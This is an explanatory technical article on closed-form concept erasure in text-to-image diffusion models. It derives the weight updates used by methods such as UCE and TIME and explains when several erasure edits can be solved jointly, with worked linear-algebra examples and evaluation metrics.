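# Closed-form concept erasure in neural networks, and when several edits can be solved together

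## What is a concept erasure edit, and what makes one closed-form?

Concept erasure removes a chosen concept from what a trained neural network can produce or represent, while leaving the network's other abilities unchanged. Most of the research concerns text-to-image models, which turn a written prompt into a picture. In *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations*, Xie, Liu and Zhang (2025) describe concepts that include objects such as the Eiffel Tower, painters' styles, abstract notions such as freedom, and sensitive categories such as nudity. They distinguish erasure from machine unlearning, which tries to cancel the influence of particular training examples. An erasure edit aims only to change what the model can express.

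A provider can also keep unwanted pictures from users by filtering the outputs, but anyone who holds the code and weights of an openly released model can switch the filter off. Another option is to retrain the model on cleaned data. For Stable Diffusion, the openly released image generator used in most erasure experiments, this takes more than 150,000 hours on A100 graphics processors, according to *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). Changing some weights of the finished model avoids both problems.

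Suppose the concept to remove, called the target concept, is Bill Clinton, one of 100 celebrities to erase in a benchmark by Lu and colleagues that also includes 100 to keep. After the edit, a prompt for Clinton's portrait could reasonably produce an unspecified person instead, so the editor picks "a person" as the replacement, called the anchor. Bill Murray, who shares Clinton's first name and is in the group to keep, should look the same as before, so he is one of the retained concepts. The editor is free to choose a different anchor. *SPEED* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces Snoopy with "dog" in one demonstration and Superman with Batman in another.

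*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states the two aims as conditions on probabilities. For every target prompt, the edited model should produce an unwanted image with probability at most some small δ. For every retained prompt, the edited model's distribution of images should lie within a small distance ε of the original's. Solving for the weights directly from these conditions is infeasible because the network between prompt and image is too large and too nonlinear. Closed-form methods instead put a condition on the output of a single layer, and experiments have to test how well that condition substitutes for the original two.

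### Where the text enters the image

A linear layer multiplies its input vector c by a weight matrix W0, so each entry of the output W0c is a weighted sum of the entries of c. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1) turns (1, 1) into (2, 1), stretching the plane horizontally. The output for a weighted sum of inputs is the same weighted sum of their outputs, so knowing the outputs for two vectors is enough to work out the output for any mixture of them. This makes equations about the layer easy to solve, but it also means an edit aimed at one concept can affect another.

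Stable Diffusion has linear layers at the point where the prompt enters. It is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes some of the noise at each of a few dozen steps until an image appears. A separate text encoder (from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions) splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, its text embedding. To let the text steer the image, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, used a mechanism called cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer multiplies its description of the unfinished image by one matrix to get queries, and multiplies every text embedding c by two others:

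key = W_K c  value = W_V c

With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the layer computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

The product QKᵀ compares every location in the image with every token. The softmax turns the comparisons at each location into positive weights that add up to one, and the output there is the weighted average of the tokens' values. Loosely, a word's key determines where in the image the word has an effect, and its value determines what it contributes there. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) also describes the output as linear combinations of text embeddings multiplied by the value matrix.

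*Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov, 2023) edited W_K and W_V because keys and values depend only on the text. A given prompt produces the same keys and values at every denoising step, whatever the random starting noise, so changing them takes one equation per matrix rather than a new one for every image. Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, whose key and value matrices hold 2.2% of the diffusion model's parameters. Orgad and colleagues rewrote these matrices in about 0.4 seconds on one consumer graphics card to change the model's default assumptions, for example by making roses blue. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to erasure.

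The algebra needs one vector per concept, but a name like Bill Clinton takes up more than one token. Gandikota and colleagues match the last token of the target with the last token of the anchor, while Li and colleagues combine the tokens into a single concept embedding. Neither method captures everything, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of the word "puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

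The method can edit any linear map that carries concept information, not just those in cross-attention. Zhang and colleagues apply the same kind of update to the embedding layers of FLUX, a more recent image generator.

### The edit as a set of equations

Write W0 for either matrix before the edit and D for the change. If c is the embedding of Bill Clinton and a that of "a person", the edited layer should do to c what the original layer did to a:

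(W0 + D)c = W0a, or equivalently Dc = W0(a − c)

The right-hand side is the required change, the output wanted for the target minus the output it gets now. Bill Murray, with embedding c0, should see no change at all, so Dc0 = 0. For many concepts the embeddings become the columns of matrices: C for the targets, A for their anchors, C0 for the retained concepts. With R = W0(A − C), an exact edit satisfies

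DC = R and DC0 = 0

Whether any D can meet these demands depends on the linear relationships among the embeddings. In a two-dimensional example, Murray's embedding could be (1, 0), an arrow pointing east on a map, and Clinton's could be (1, 1), an arrow pointing north-east.

The span of a set of arrows is everything you can reach by stretching, reversing and adding them. Murray's arrow alone spans the east–west line, and Murray's and Clinton's arrows together span the whole map. Arrows are linearly independent when none lies in the span of the others. Murray's and Clinton's arrows are independent, but (1, 0) and (2, 0) are not, nor are any three arrows on a flat map. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions among its columns, so a matrix with Murray's and Clinton's arrows as columns has rank 2, and one with columns (1, 0) and (2, 0) has rank 1.

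The null space of a matrix is the set of inputs that it turns into zero. For example, if a matrix's output depends only on the northward part of an arrow, its null space is the east–west line. Writers on erasure also use "the null space of the retained concepts" to mean the directions at right angles to every retained embedding, which on this map is the north–south line. A change D that depends only on the northward part of its input has no effect on Murray, whose arrow has no northward part, but still acts on Clinton, whose arrow has one.

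Projecting a vector onto a line gives its component along that line. Clinton's vector, (1, 1), projects onto the east–west line as (1, 0). The remainder, (0, 1), is the component perpendicular to Murray's vector. The matrix for this projection has no inverse because it maps both (2, 0) and (2, 5) to (2, 0). Its pseudoinverse returns the shortest vector that could have produced the output, here (2, 0).

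When no matrix can meet all the requirements of an edit, least squares picks the weights with the smallest sum of squared errors. Zhang and colleagues compare this to fitting a line through scattered points, and warn that the line need not pass through any of them. Suppose Clinton's arrow were the same as Murray's, and the edit had to change the output by 2 for Clinton and by 0 for Murray. Least squares would change both by 1, which minimizes the squared error but leaves Clinton half erased and Murray half damaged.

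### A formula, or many small steps

A squared error on a linear layer is a quadratic function of the weights, shaped like a bowl. At the bottom of the bowl the slope is zero, and the slope of a quadratic is itself linear in the weights, so finding the bottom means solving a system of linear equations. A fixed number of matrix operations does that, and such a weight change, with no training by gradients, is what closed-form means here. (If the bowl has a flat floor, with many equally good weights, the pseudoinverse selects the smallest change.)

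An example with one weight shows how a closed-form solution differs from training. To minimise (3w − 6)², we can set the slope to zero and solve for w = 2. Gradient descent instead starts from an initial value, say w = 0, and repeatedly moves against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, it moves to 1.8, then 1.98, then 1.998. It approaches the same answer, but the formula avoids the repeated steps and the need to choose a step size and stopping point.

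Closed-form and iterative erasure usually have different objectives as well. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) gives a general objective for each. Under both, the edited model should treat the target as the original model treated the replacement. Fine-tuning, the common form of iterative erasure, tries to match the noise prediction of the whole diffusion network, while a closed-form edit tries to match the output of one matrix. No formula gives the minimum for the whole network, so fine-tuning must go step by step, but its objective is much more closely tied to the generated image. Even when a closed-form edit brings its own error to zero, it guarantees only that one layer now gives, for one particular input vector, the output that the replacement used to get. Some methods combine the two approaches. MACE, for example, uses a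 formula to remove traces of the target from the words around it, then trains a small add-on for each target and merges the add-ons with a second formula.

### Measuring an erasure

The layer equations do not show what the edited model's images will look like, so researchers generate images and score them. For celebrities, they usually use the GIPHY Celebrity Detector, a face classifier. Erased accuracy is the share of images prompted with erased names in which the detector's top prediction is the person named; lower is better. Retained accuracy is the same share for people the edit should preserve; higher is better. Li and colleagues generate 500 images for each group from five prompt templates.

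To combine the two into one number, Lu and colleagues take the harmonic mean of 1 minus erased accuracy and retained accuracy:

H = 2 / (1/(1 − erased accuracy) + 1/retained accuracy)

A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of the two numbers it combines, here the retained accuracy and 100 minus the "erased" accuracy. In the 100-celebrity test of Li and colleagues, the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 has an erased accuracy of 90.18% and a retained accuracy of 89.66%. An ordinary average would give nearly 50 points to this model, in which nobody has been erased, and exactly 50 to a model that draws only noise. The harmonic mean gives 17.70 and 0. Lu and colleagues report 6.79 for the same unedited model, since their detector recognised 96.48% of the people marked for erasure. The two groups generated images with different samplers and different numbers of steps, which may explain the gap.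 Comparing scores across papers therefore requires each paper's score for the unedited model.

Erased accuracy doesn't measure what the model generates in place of the target. Lu and colleagues found that two variants of a fine-tuning method called ESD erased celebrities effectively but left fewer faces in the images, so a request for an erased person could produce something with no human likeness. Under detector-based scoring, that result counts as a success, just as an image of a plausible stranger would. The score also depends on how the labels are defined. Zhang and colleagues treat "cassette player" and "tape player" as one category, because otherwise an intact cassette player classified as a "tape player" would count as erased.

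A larger gap comes from testing with names only. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) tested five erasure methods on prompts that describe a concept without naming it. After the shoe brand Converse was erased, a description of black canvas high-tops with a star in a circle still produced the logo. Most of the methods did noticeably worse on such descriptions than on names. An erased accuracy near zero may therefore mean only that the model no longer connects the name to the concept, which it can still draw.

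An edit can score well on retained accuracy by changing little. Lu and colleagues observed high retention in three methods that had barely erased anyone, so retained accuracy should be read together with erased accuracy. The score also depends on who is in the retained group. Wei and colleagues found that most methods harm concepts similar to the target more than randomly chosen ones, so testing on a random group tends to understate the damage. And a classifier only identifies the person, so it can miss large changes in how Bill Murray looks if he is still recognisable.

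CLIP score measures how well an image fits its prompt, based on the similarity of the vectors that CLIP assigns to each. Researchers want it low for target prompts and high for other prompts, which they usually sample from the captions of MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. However, Li and colleagues argue that once the target is gone, a further drop signals over-erasure at the expense of other concepts. Their edit lowered the score for Snoopy from 28.51 to 23.50, while a rival method, RECE, lowered it to 18.38 but altered the images of Mickey Mouse more. The argument favors their own method, which did not get the lowest score, but the Mickey Mouse figures support it.

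Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares two sets of images by passing both through an image-recognition network, summarising each set by the mean and covariance of the resulting features, and measuring the distance between the summaries. Two papers that report FID for edited models use different comparison sets, so their scores are not directly comparable. Lu and colleagues compare the edited model's output with real photographs, so the unedited model itself scores 14.04, and an edit can appear to improve on that. They saw no consistent trend in FID and ask only that it stay within a reasonable range. Li and colleagues compare images from before and after the edit, so any distance counts as drift.

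CLIP score and FID are averages over many images, so they can hold steady while individual images change. When Gandikota and colleagues erased 100 artists, the CLIP score on MS-COCO captions went from 31.32 to 30.08 and FID against photographs from 14.49 to 15.09. LPIPS, which estimates the visible difference between two images made from the same prompt and starting noise, was 0.30, compared with 0.05 after a single erasure. Wei and colleagues also found FID comparable to the original model's or better for most of their five methods. Yet in the same tests, erased concepts reappeared when prompts described them, and the images shifted, to varying degrees, towards men and white people.

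## How is the weight update for one concept worked out?

Gandikota and colleagues compute the new weights with a formula they call Unified Concept Editing (UCE). It comes from a line of work that treats a weight matrix as a memory for pairs of vectors, an idea that goes back to Kohonen and Anderson in 1972. Given the first vector of a pair, the matrix should return the second. To store many pairs at once, put the inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the outputs in the columns of Y, and look for a W with WX ≈ Y. The least-squares answer is W = YX⁺, where X⁺ is the pseudoinverse of X, as *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) explains. (Writers in this tradition call the inputs "keys" and the outputs "values". In cross-attention, keys and values are both outputs, and the words keep that meaning here.)

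If a layer is a memory, you can change what the network does with one input by overwriting one stored pair and disturbing the rest as little as possible. *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020) used this to edit image generators. A user could, for example, turn every dome into a tree. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the method to image classifiers, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* applied it to facts in a language model. The 2020 paper made the problem manageable by changing a single layer and measuring the error at that layer's output instead of in the finished image, and closed-form erasure still depends on both simplifications.

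Orgad and colleagues brought the approach to text-to-image models with a method called TIME. To make roses blue, they take the prompts "a pack of roses" and "a pack of blue roses" and pair each word of the first with the same word in the second. They leave out "blue", which has no match, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the second prompt's embedding of "roses". The new weights should give the first prompt's "roses" embedding the output that the old weights gave the second's. To limit side effects, TIME adds a penalty λ‖W − W0‖², which is λ times the sum of the squared changes to the weights.

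The edits worked on the prompts used to make them. CLIP classified 88.1% of the images as having the new attribute, up from 10.5%. But on neighbouring prompts that should have stayed the same, the share of images with the old appearance fell from 90.1% to 68.3%. Gandikota and colleagues point out that TIME's penalty protects every input direction equally, whether or not any concept lies there. Their own formula lets the editor specify which concepts to preserve.

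### Solving for the weights

Take one target with embedding c, an anchor with embedding a, and retained concepts in the columns of C0. UCE chooses the W that minimises

‖Wc − W0a‖² + ‖WC0 − W0C0‖²

The first term, the erasure error, measures how far the new output for Bill Clinton is from the old output for "a person". The second term, the retention error, adds up how far the outputs for Bill Murray and the other retained concepts have moved.

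In the next steps, cᵀ is the vector c written as a row. The product cᵀx is then a single number, the inner product of c and x, while a product such as acᵀ is a whole matrix, with every entry of a multiplied by every entry of c. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero gives

2(Wc − W0a)cᵀ + 2(W − W0)C0C0ᵀ = 0

Write K0 for C0C0ᵀ, and move everything that contains W to the left:

W(ccᵀ + K0) = W0(acᵀ + K0)

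With N = ccᵀ + K0, the solution is

W = W0(acᵀ + K0)N⁻¹

This is the form that Gandikota and colleagues give. Subtracting the original weights makes it easier to read. Since W0 is the same as W0(ccᵀ + K0)N⁻¹, the K0 terms cancel, and the change D = W − W0 is

D = W0(a − c)cᵀN⁻¹ = r cᵀN⁻¹

where r = W0(a − c) is the required change for this target.

So D is a column vector, r, times a row vector, cᵀN⁻¹. Every column of such a matrix is a multiple of r, which means its rank is one. For any input x, the edit adds

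Dx = (cᵀN⁻¹x) r

The bracket is a single number that determines how far the edit moves the layer's output along r, the direction from Clinton's output to that of "a person". The edit can only move the output along r, whatever the prompt. If the number is zero for Murray, his output doesn't change, and if it is 0.3, his output moves by 30% of the change meant for Clinton.

The formula requires N to be invertible, which it isn't when there are only a few concepts. Each concept adds at most one to the rank of N. Embeddings in Stable Diffusion 1.4 have 768 entries, so N needs rank 768, but one target and 100 retained concepts give it a rank of at most 101. Infinitely many weight matrices then fit the data equally well. Gandikota and colleagues fix this by adding one artificial retained concept for each coordinate direction of the embedding space. Together these add the identity matrix I to K0.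 If you weight them by λ and drop the named retained concepts, the formula becomes TIME's. Novello and Tonello (2026), in *EMPTY SPACE*, weight the two kinds of retained concept separately, so that K0 = λ₁C0C0ᵀ + λ₂I, and set both weights to 1.

Gandikota and colleagues also recover the update of MEMIT, a method for writing many facts into a language model at once. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) derives that update in the same way, from the assumption that the original weights already fit the stored pairs as well as possible. This has to be assumed for a language model, because nobody has a list of the pairs, but it is true by definition in UCE, where the outputs to keep are whatever W0 gives.

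### How much of the change gets through

Suppose c has length one and the only retention is a uniform penalty of strength k, so K0 = kI. Then

Nc = c(cᵀc) + kc = (1 + k)c

and therefore cᵀN⁻¹ = cᵀ/(1 + k). The edit and its effect on the target are

D = rcᵀ/(1 + k)  Dc = r/(1 + k)

At k = 0.1, the target gets 91% of the required change. At k = 1, it gets 50%, so the new output for Clinton is halfway between his old output and the output for "a person".

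Even a tiny penalty leaves the erasure incomplete. If the edit makes a fraction f of the required change, the erasure error is proportional to (1 − f)² and the penalty to kf², where k sets the penalty's strength. Reducing f slightly below 1 lowers the penalty by more than it raises the erasure error, so the best compromise is always below 1.

Real embeddings have lengths much greater than one. The fraction is ‖c‖²/(‖c‖² + k), so a penalty's effect depends on its size relative to the squared length of c. Orgad and colleagues tested TIME with penalties from 0.01 to 100,000. At 1,000, 46.6% of related prompts still showed the new attribute, down from 60.2% at 0.1, even though an embedding of length one would receive only 0.1% of the change. At 100,000, that share fell to 21.6%, and the share of unrelated prompts left intact rose from 67.8% to 81.6%. Below 0.01, the solution became numerically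 unstable, as expected when N is close to having no inverse.

Orgad and colleagues also used incomplete edits to balance the genders in pictures of a profession, searching for the penalty that would produce the partial change they wanted. For "CEO" they chose 60,000, which raised the share of female figures from 4.0% to 35.2% on test prompts. No single value suits every concept, and the penalties ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks.

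Named retained concepts weaken erasure too. Take Murray at (1, 0) and Clinton at (1, 1) again, the arrows pointing east and north-east, and put different terms into K0:

| Terms in K0 | Clinton's share of the required change | Murray's shift, as a share of r |
|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 67% | 33% |
| Identity and Murray | 60% | 20% |
| Identity and Murray, with Murray weighted 10 times | 52% | 4% |
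| Murray only, no identity | 100% | 0% |

Clinton's arrow has an eastward part, which it shares with Murray's, and a northward part of its own. Giving Murray more weight penalizes the output more for depending on the eastward part, so the edit has to rely on the northward part. That part is shorter than the whole arrow, and the identity penalty reduces the edit by a larger fraction when the vector is shorter. Without the identity term, the edit could meet the Clinton and Murray targets exactly, because the two arrows are linearly independent. But in a space of 768 dimensions, N would then have no inverse, and the editor would have to use a pseudoinverse.

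A heavier weight on the erasure term brings Clinton closer to 100%, but it scales up Murray's shift by the same factor, because with a single target, changing the weight only multiplies D by a number. In the second row of the table, Murray moves a third as far as Clinton at any weight. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that the more a retained embedding overlaps with the target, in an inner product weighted by N⁻¹, the larger its shift is relative to the target's.

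With raw embeddings and one target, the loss from the identity term seems to be small. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object from Stable Diffusion, one at a time, without naming any concepts to retain. A classifier's accuracy on the erased class fell from 78.2% to 2.6% on average, while its accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 78.2% to 79.8%. The highest accuracy on an erased class was 14.8%, for garbage trucks.

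### Choosing the anchor

The anchor determines r. For the painter Kelly McKernan, Gandikota and colleagues use "art" as the anchor, and for nudity they use the empty prompt, which stands for no particular content. If the layer's outputs for the anchor and the target are far apart, r is long, and the edit shifts the output further for every input that overlaps with the target. Zhang and colleagues can compute the anchor instead of picking it by hand, by projecting the target's embedding onto the span of several safe concepts. This gives the nearest vector built from those concepts alone, which they argue generally makes the weight change smaller.

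The original model also has to be able to draw the anchor, because this kind of edit redirects one input to an output the model can already produce. Orgad and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how well the unedited model drew a destination prompt and how well the edit towards it worked.

### Which tokens stand for the concept

CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the last token of a name carries information from the whole name. This is a reason to edit only that token, as UCE does, but the earlier tokens also have their own keys and values. When Zhang and colleagues tested UCE on ten objects, accuracy on the erased object was 6% or lower for eight of them, 12% for the cassette player and 56% for the golf ball. The last tokens of those two names are "player" and "ball", and after an edit to "ball", the model may still generate a golf ball from "golf". I doubt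 that editing only the last token fully explains these results, though.

 Gandikota and colleagues report 0.8% for golf balls with the same formula, and the two groups may have used different anchors.

Orgad and colleagues fit every token of the prompt, along with three rephrasings that begin "A photo of", "An image of" and "A picture of". At a penalty of 0.1, the rephrasings raised success on related prompts from 60.2% to 67.8% and lowered the share of unrelated prompts left intact from 67.8% to 65.4%. The test covered only eight edits, so the smaller difference could be noise.

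Words outside the name also matter because the text encoder uses self-attention, which builds each token's vector partly from other tokens. In "Bill Clinton at a desk", the embeddings of "at", "a", "desk" and the end marker all depend on the name before them. This is how Lu and colleagues could generate an image of a puppy from the end marker alone. UCE can miss such traces because its rank-one edit changes the output for "desk" only in proportion to cᵀN⁻¹x, where x is the embedding of "desk". That number can be small even when x contains enough information about Clinton to affect the picture. Lu and colleagues apply the same kind of least-squares formula to the surrounding words, so that a word next to "airplane" gets the key and value it would have had next to "sky".

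### Which matrices to edit

An edit can change the key matrices, the value matrices or both. In the eight-edit test, changing only the values succeeded on 59.8% of related prompts and left 69.4% of unrelated ones intact. Changing both raised success on related prompts to 67.8% but left only 65.4% of unrelated ones intact. Orgad and colleagues chose to edit both because the harmonic mean of the two scores was slightly higher, and UCE does the same.

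The text embeddings go directly into every cross-attention layer, so N is the same for all of them. The row vector cᵀN⁻¹ therefore only has to be computed once, while r is computed for each matrix. In a language model, however, an edit to one layer changes the inputs of all later layers, so MEMIT has to recompute those inputs after every layer it updates, as *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* describes.

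Larger models may need more than this. The key and value matrices hold 19 million parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in its successor, SDXL. When Novello and Tonello used UCE to erase Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still recognised his style in 86% of the images. They suspect that UCE spreads tiny changes over the whole matrix, so they add a penalty that sets most of the weights to zero, which requires repeated steps. With the penalty, recognition of Van Gogh's style fell to 72%, but recognition of Picasso's, which they wanted to keep, fell from 100% to 58%. The experiment doesn't establish that spread-out changes were the problem.

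FLUX has no separate cross-attention layers. Its attention blocks process text and image tokens together, so after the first block the text vectors depend on the unfinished image. The equation for D needs a fixed vector c, but no single vector represents the concept at every denoising step. Zhang and colleagues edit FLUX in the earlier embedding layers, where a token still has the same vector in every prompt. The advantage they cite is that the model has not yet added information about the token's position.

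An edit made before the encoder mixes the tokens also changes what the encoder passes on to the surrounding words. But at that stage "Bill" has the same vector in "Bill Clinton" and "Bill Murray", so an edit to that token would affect both men. In tests on FLUX, UCE lowered the average accuracy on erased objects from 90.6% to 23.9%, and accuracy on the other objects dropped by 2.2 points. Churches (63%), gas pumps (73%) and golf balls (76%) accounted for most of the remaining recognition.

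## When can edits for several concepts be solved as one linear system?

A provider that has to remove one celebrity or artist will usually have to remove more. The formula for a single target extends to many without changing shape. With the target embeddings in the columns of C and the required changes in the columns of R, Gandikota and colleagues obtain

D = RCᵀ(CCᵀ + K0)⁻¹

where K0 holds the retention terms, as before. This formula returns a weight change for any list of concepts, so getting an answer from it doesn't show that the edits fit together.

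Edits are compatible if a single D gives every target exactly its required change. They are additive if computing an edit for each target separately and adding the results gives that same D. For example, edits to two embeddings at a 50-degree angle are always compatible but almost never additive.

### Compatibility

Setting aside the retained concepts for now, suppose an editor wants to erase three targets, and the third embedding is the sum of the other two (c3 = c1 + c2). Because D is linear, Dc3 = Dc1 + Dc2, so D can produce the required changes r1, r2 and r3 only if r3 = r1 + r2.

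A dependence among the targets is a list of coefficients x, not all zero, with Cx = 0. The equation DC = R has an exact solution if and only if Rx = 0 for every such x.

If DC = R and Cx = 0, then Rx = DCx = 0. Conversely, suppose Rx = 0 whenever Cx = 0. Every vector in the span of the targets equals Cx for some x, so we can define D to send it to Rx. This is unambiguous because if Cx = Cy, then C(x − y) = 0, so Rx = Ry by assumption. We also define D to send every vector orthogonal to the span to zero. This D satisfies DC = R and has the smallest sum of squared entries of any exact solution. It equals RC⁺, where C⁺ is the pseudoinverse of C.

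Linearly independent embeddings have no dependences to check, so their edits are always compatible, even if the embeddings are only one degree apart.

In erasure, R = W0(A − C), so when Cx = 0 the condition reduces to W0Ax = 0. This means that any linear dependence among the targets must also hold among the original outputs for their anchors. If all targets share one anchor a, then Ax is a times the sum of the coefficients in x, so that sum must be zero unless W0a is zero. A target that is the average of two others meets this condition, because the coefficients are ½, ½ and −1. A target that is the sum of two others does not, because linearity would give it twice the anchor's output, while the edit requires that output only once.

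Such conflicts occur in language models. MEMIT, which writes many facts at once, takes each fact's input vector at the last token of its subject (Tian, He and colleagues, *AnyEdit++*, 2026). Two facts about the same person therefore have nearly the same input vector but need different outputs. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) compared two sets of invented facts that were identical except that in one set every fact had the same subject. Larger batches had virtually no effect on success when the subjects differed, but when the subject was the same, success dropped sharply with only two facts in the batch and was below 50% with ten. The same problem arises for the token "Bill" in FLUX's embedding layer, where the input vectors are identical and one input vector cannot have two outputs.

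### Additivity

For one target alone, with no retention terms, the smallest exact edit is r_i c_iᵀ/‖c_i‖². Add up such edits for several targets and apply the total to target j. The output moves by r_j, as intended, but also by

r_i (c_iᵀc_j)/‖c_i‖²

for every other target i. The inner products in these leaks are the entries of the Gram matrix, CᵀC. If every embedding has length one, the matrix has ones on its diagonal and the cosines between targets everywhere else, and each cosine is the fraction of one target's change that leaks onto another.

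The sum of single edits equals the joint solution RC⁺, whatever the required changes, if and only if the embeddings are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. To see this, write N for the diagonal matrix of squared lengths, so that the sum of single edits is RN⁻¹Cᵀ. Orthogonal embeddings have CᵀC = N and are independent, so C⁺ = (CᵀC)⁻¹Cᵀ = N⁻¹Cᵀ, and the two solutions agree. Conversely, if they agree for every R, then C⁺ = N⁻¹Cᵀ, and multiplying by C gives C⁺C = N⁻¹CᵀC. The right-hand side has ones along its diagonal. The left-hand side is a projection, whose diagonal entries add up to its rank, so its rank equals the number of targets. The only projection of that size and rank is the identity, and therefore CᵀC = N. (For one particular R the leaks can cancel by coincidence.)

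Take two targets with invented embeddings of length one, Bill Clinton at (1, 0, 0) and Tom Cruise at (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their cosine is 0.6, so summed single edits leak 60% of each man's required change onto the other. The joint solution is

D = r1(1, −0.75, 0) + r2(0, 1.25, 0)

The first row vector has inner product 1 with Clinton and 1 × 0.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 0 with Cruise. The second has inner product 0 with Clinton and 1.25 × 0.8 = 1 with Cruise, so neither edit affects the other's target. The last column of the table adds a bystander at (0, 1, 0), a concept that is neither a target nor on the list to retain.

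| | Change for Clinton | Change for Cruise | Change for the bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of single edits | r1 + 0.6r2 | 0.6r1 + r2 | 0.8r2 |
| Joint solution | r1 | r2 | −0.75r1 + 1.25r2 |

The joint solution always gives the correct result for the targets, but its effect on the bystander depends on how r1 and r2 relate. If both equal r, the joint solution moves the bystander by 0.5r, which is less than the summed edits do. If r2 = −r1, it moves the bystander by twice the length of r1, while the summed edits move it by only 0.8 times that length.

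Some methods add up separate edits and try to reduce their overlap. *GRACE* (2026) trains a small add-on module for each concept and gives less weight to modules whose directions overlap with those of other active concepts. For single directions, its overlap score is the squared cosine, here 0.36. Reweighting helps when the required changes are the same. If both are r, the summed edits change each target's output by 1.6r, and multiplying each edit by 0.625 corrects this exactly. But if r1 and r2 point in different directions, Clinton's output includes some of r2 at any positive weight. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) suggests replacing the target directions with orthogonal ones before summing, which in the example turns Cruise's direction into (0, 1, 0). This suits that paper's method, which subtracts the targets' directions from the value vectors during generation. But if the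 goal is to redirect Cruise, his output moves by 0.6r1 + 0.8r2 instead of r2.

### When similarity is costly

Let two targets have length one and cosine p. If their required changes are r and −r, the joint solution is

D = r(c1 − c2)ᵀ/(1 − p)

and if both are r, it is

D = r(c1 + c2)ᵀ/(1 + p)

The vector c1 − c2 has length √(2(1 − p)), and c1 + c2 has length √(2(1 + p)). The update is therefore √(2/(1 − p)) times as large as a single edit with the same r for opposite changes, and √(2/(1 + p)) times as large for equal ones.

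| Cosine p | Opposite changes | Equal changes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 0.6 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 4.47 | 1.03 |
| 0.99 | 14.1 | 1.00 |

When the two targets need opposite changes, D must amplify the small difference between them, and it amplifies every other input's component along that direction by the same factor. Suppose p = 0.99 and another input has an inner product of 0.50 with the first target and 0.45 with the second. Its output moves by (0.50 − 0.45)/0.01 = 5 times r, five times the change meant for either target. If the targets need equal changes instead, its output moves by 0.95/1.99, or 48% of r.

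Near-synonyms with a common anchor fall on the cheap side. If two targets share the anchor a, their required changes are W0(a − c1) and W0(a − c2), which differ only by W0(c2 − c1). As the embeddings get closer, the changes do too. The exact edit then satisfies

D(c1 − c2) = −W0(c1 − c2)

so along the direction that separates the targets, D amplifies no more than the original weights did. It only cancels what they did there, so that both names get the same output. An editor can therefore send "Bill Clinton" and "President Clinton" to "a person" without a large update, however similar the two embeddings are. Different anchors add a term W0(a1 − a2) to the right-hand side, and that term doesn't shrink as the targets approach each other. Sending "Superman" to Batman and "Clark Kent" to "a journalist" could be expensive for this reason.

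Correcting gender balance can be difficult in a joint solve because a profession that the model draws mostly as men and one that it draws mostly as women need opposite changes, though the embeddings of both describe people at work. Gandikota and colleagues scored 35 professions from 0 (equal numbers of men and women) to 1 (a single gender). TIME, which protects all directions equally, lowered the average from 0.67 to 0.44 but raised the score for "counselor" from 0.06 to 0.74. Gandikota and colleagues attribute TIME's results to interference between the professions. They reached an average of 0.22 by repeating the solve, adjusting the changes each time, and moving each profession to the retained list once it was balanced. "Counselor" still ended at 0.40, up from 0.06 in the unedited model.

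*EAMET* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle to facts in language models. Many different outputs can lead a model to state a new fact, which leaves some freedom in choosing the required changes R. EAMET searches for changes whose similarities match those among the input vectors, so that when one fact's change also affects a similar fact, it does little harm. On six models, this kept the success rate at about 90% with 10,000 facts. In erasure, the similarities can be matched by choosing suitable anchors.

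Their evidence that misalignment causes failure is weaker. When they increased the number of facts edited with MEMIT from 200 to 1,000, accuracy on LLaMA2-7B fell from 98.5% to 86.8%, and the total misalignment score rose from 79 to 554. But the total grows with the number of facts, and the score per fact rose from 0.40 to 0.55. On Deepseek-7B, the score per fact rose more, from 0.34 to 0.56, yet accuracy fell by only 1.7 points.

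A shared anchor is benign for the targets, but not necessarily for bystanders. Suppose n targets of length one have cosine 0.5 with each other and the same required change r, and the only retention is a uniform penalty of strength 1. A bystander with cosine 0.3 to every target then moves by

0.3n/(1 + 0.5(n − 1) + 1)

times r. That is 15% of r with one target, 46% with ten and 58% with a hundred. The targets reinforce one another along the direction they have in common, and an unlisted concept that shares the direction goes along with them. The anchor itself can move too, since nothing in DC = R says that Da = 0. An editor who wants "a person" to keep its old output has to put it on the retained list.

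### Interference under a penalty

The exact solution RC⁺ ignores retention. With an invertible K0, Gandikota and colleagues' formula makes a compromise instead, and the change that the targets actually receive is DC rather than R. Define a Gram matrix in which K0⁻¹ weights the inner products:

G = CᵀK0⁻¹C

Multiplying out both sides confirms that (I + G)Cᵀ = CᵀK0⁻¹(K0 + CCᵀ). Rearranging this gives Cᵀ(CCᵀ + K0)⁻¹ = (I + G)⁻¹CᵀK0⁻¹, and so

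DC = R(I + G)⁻¹G

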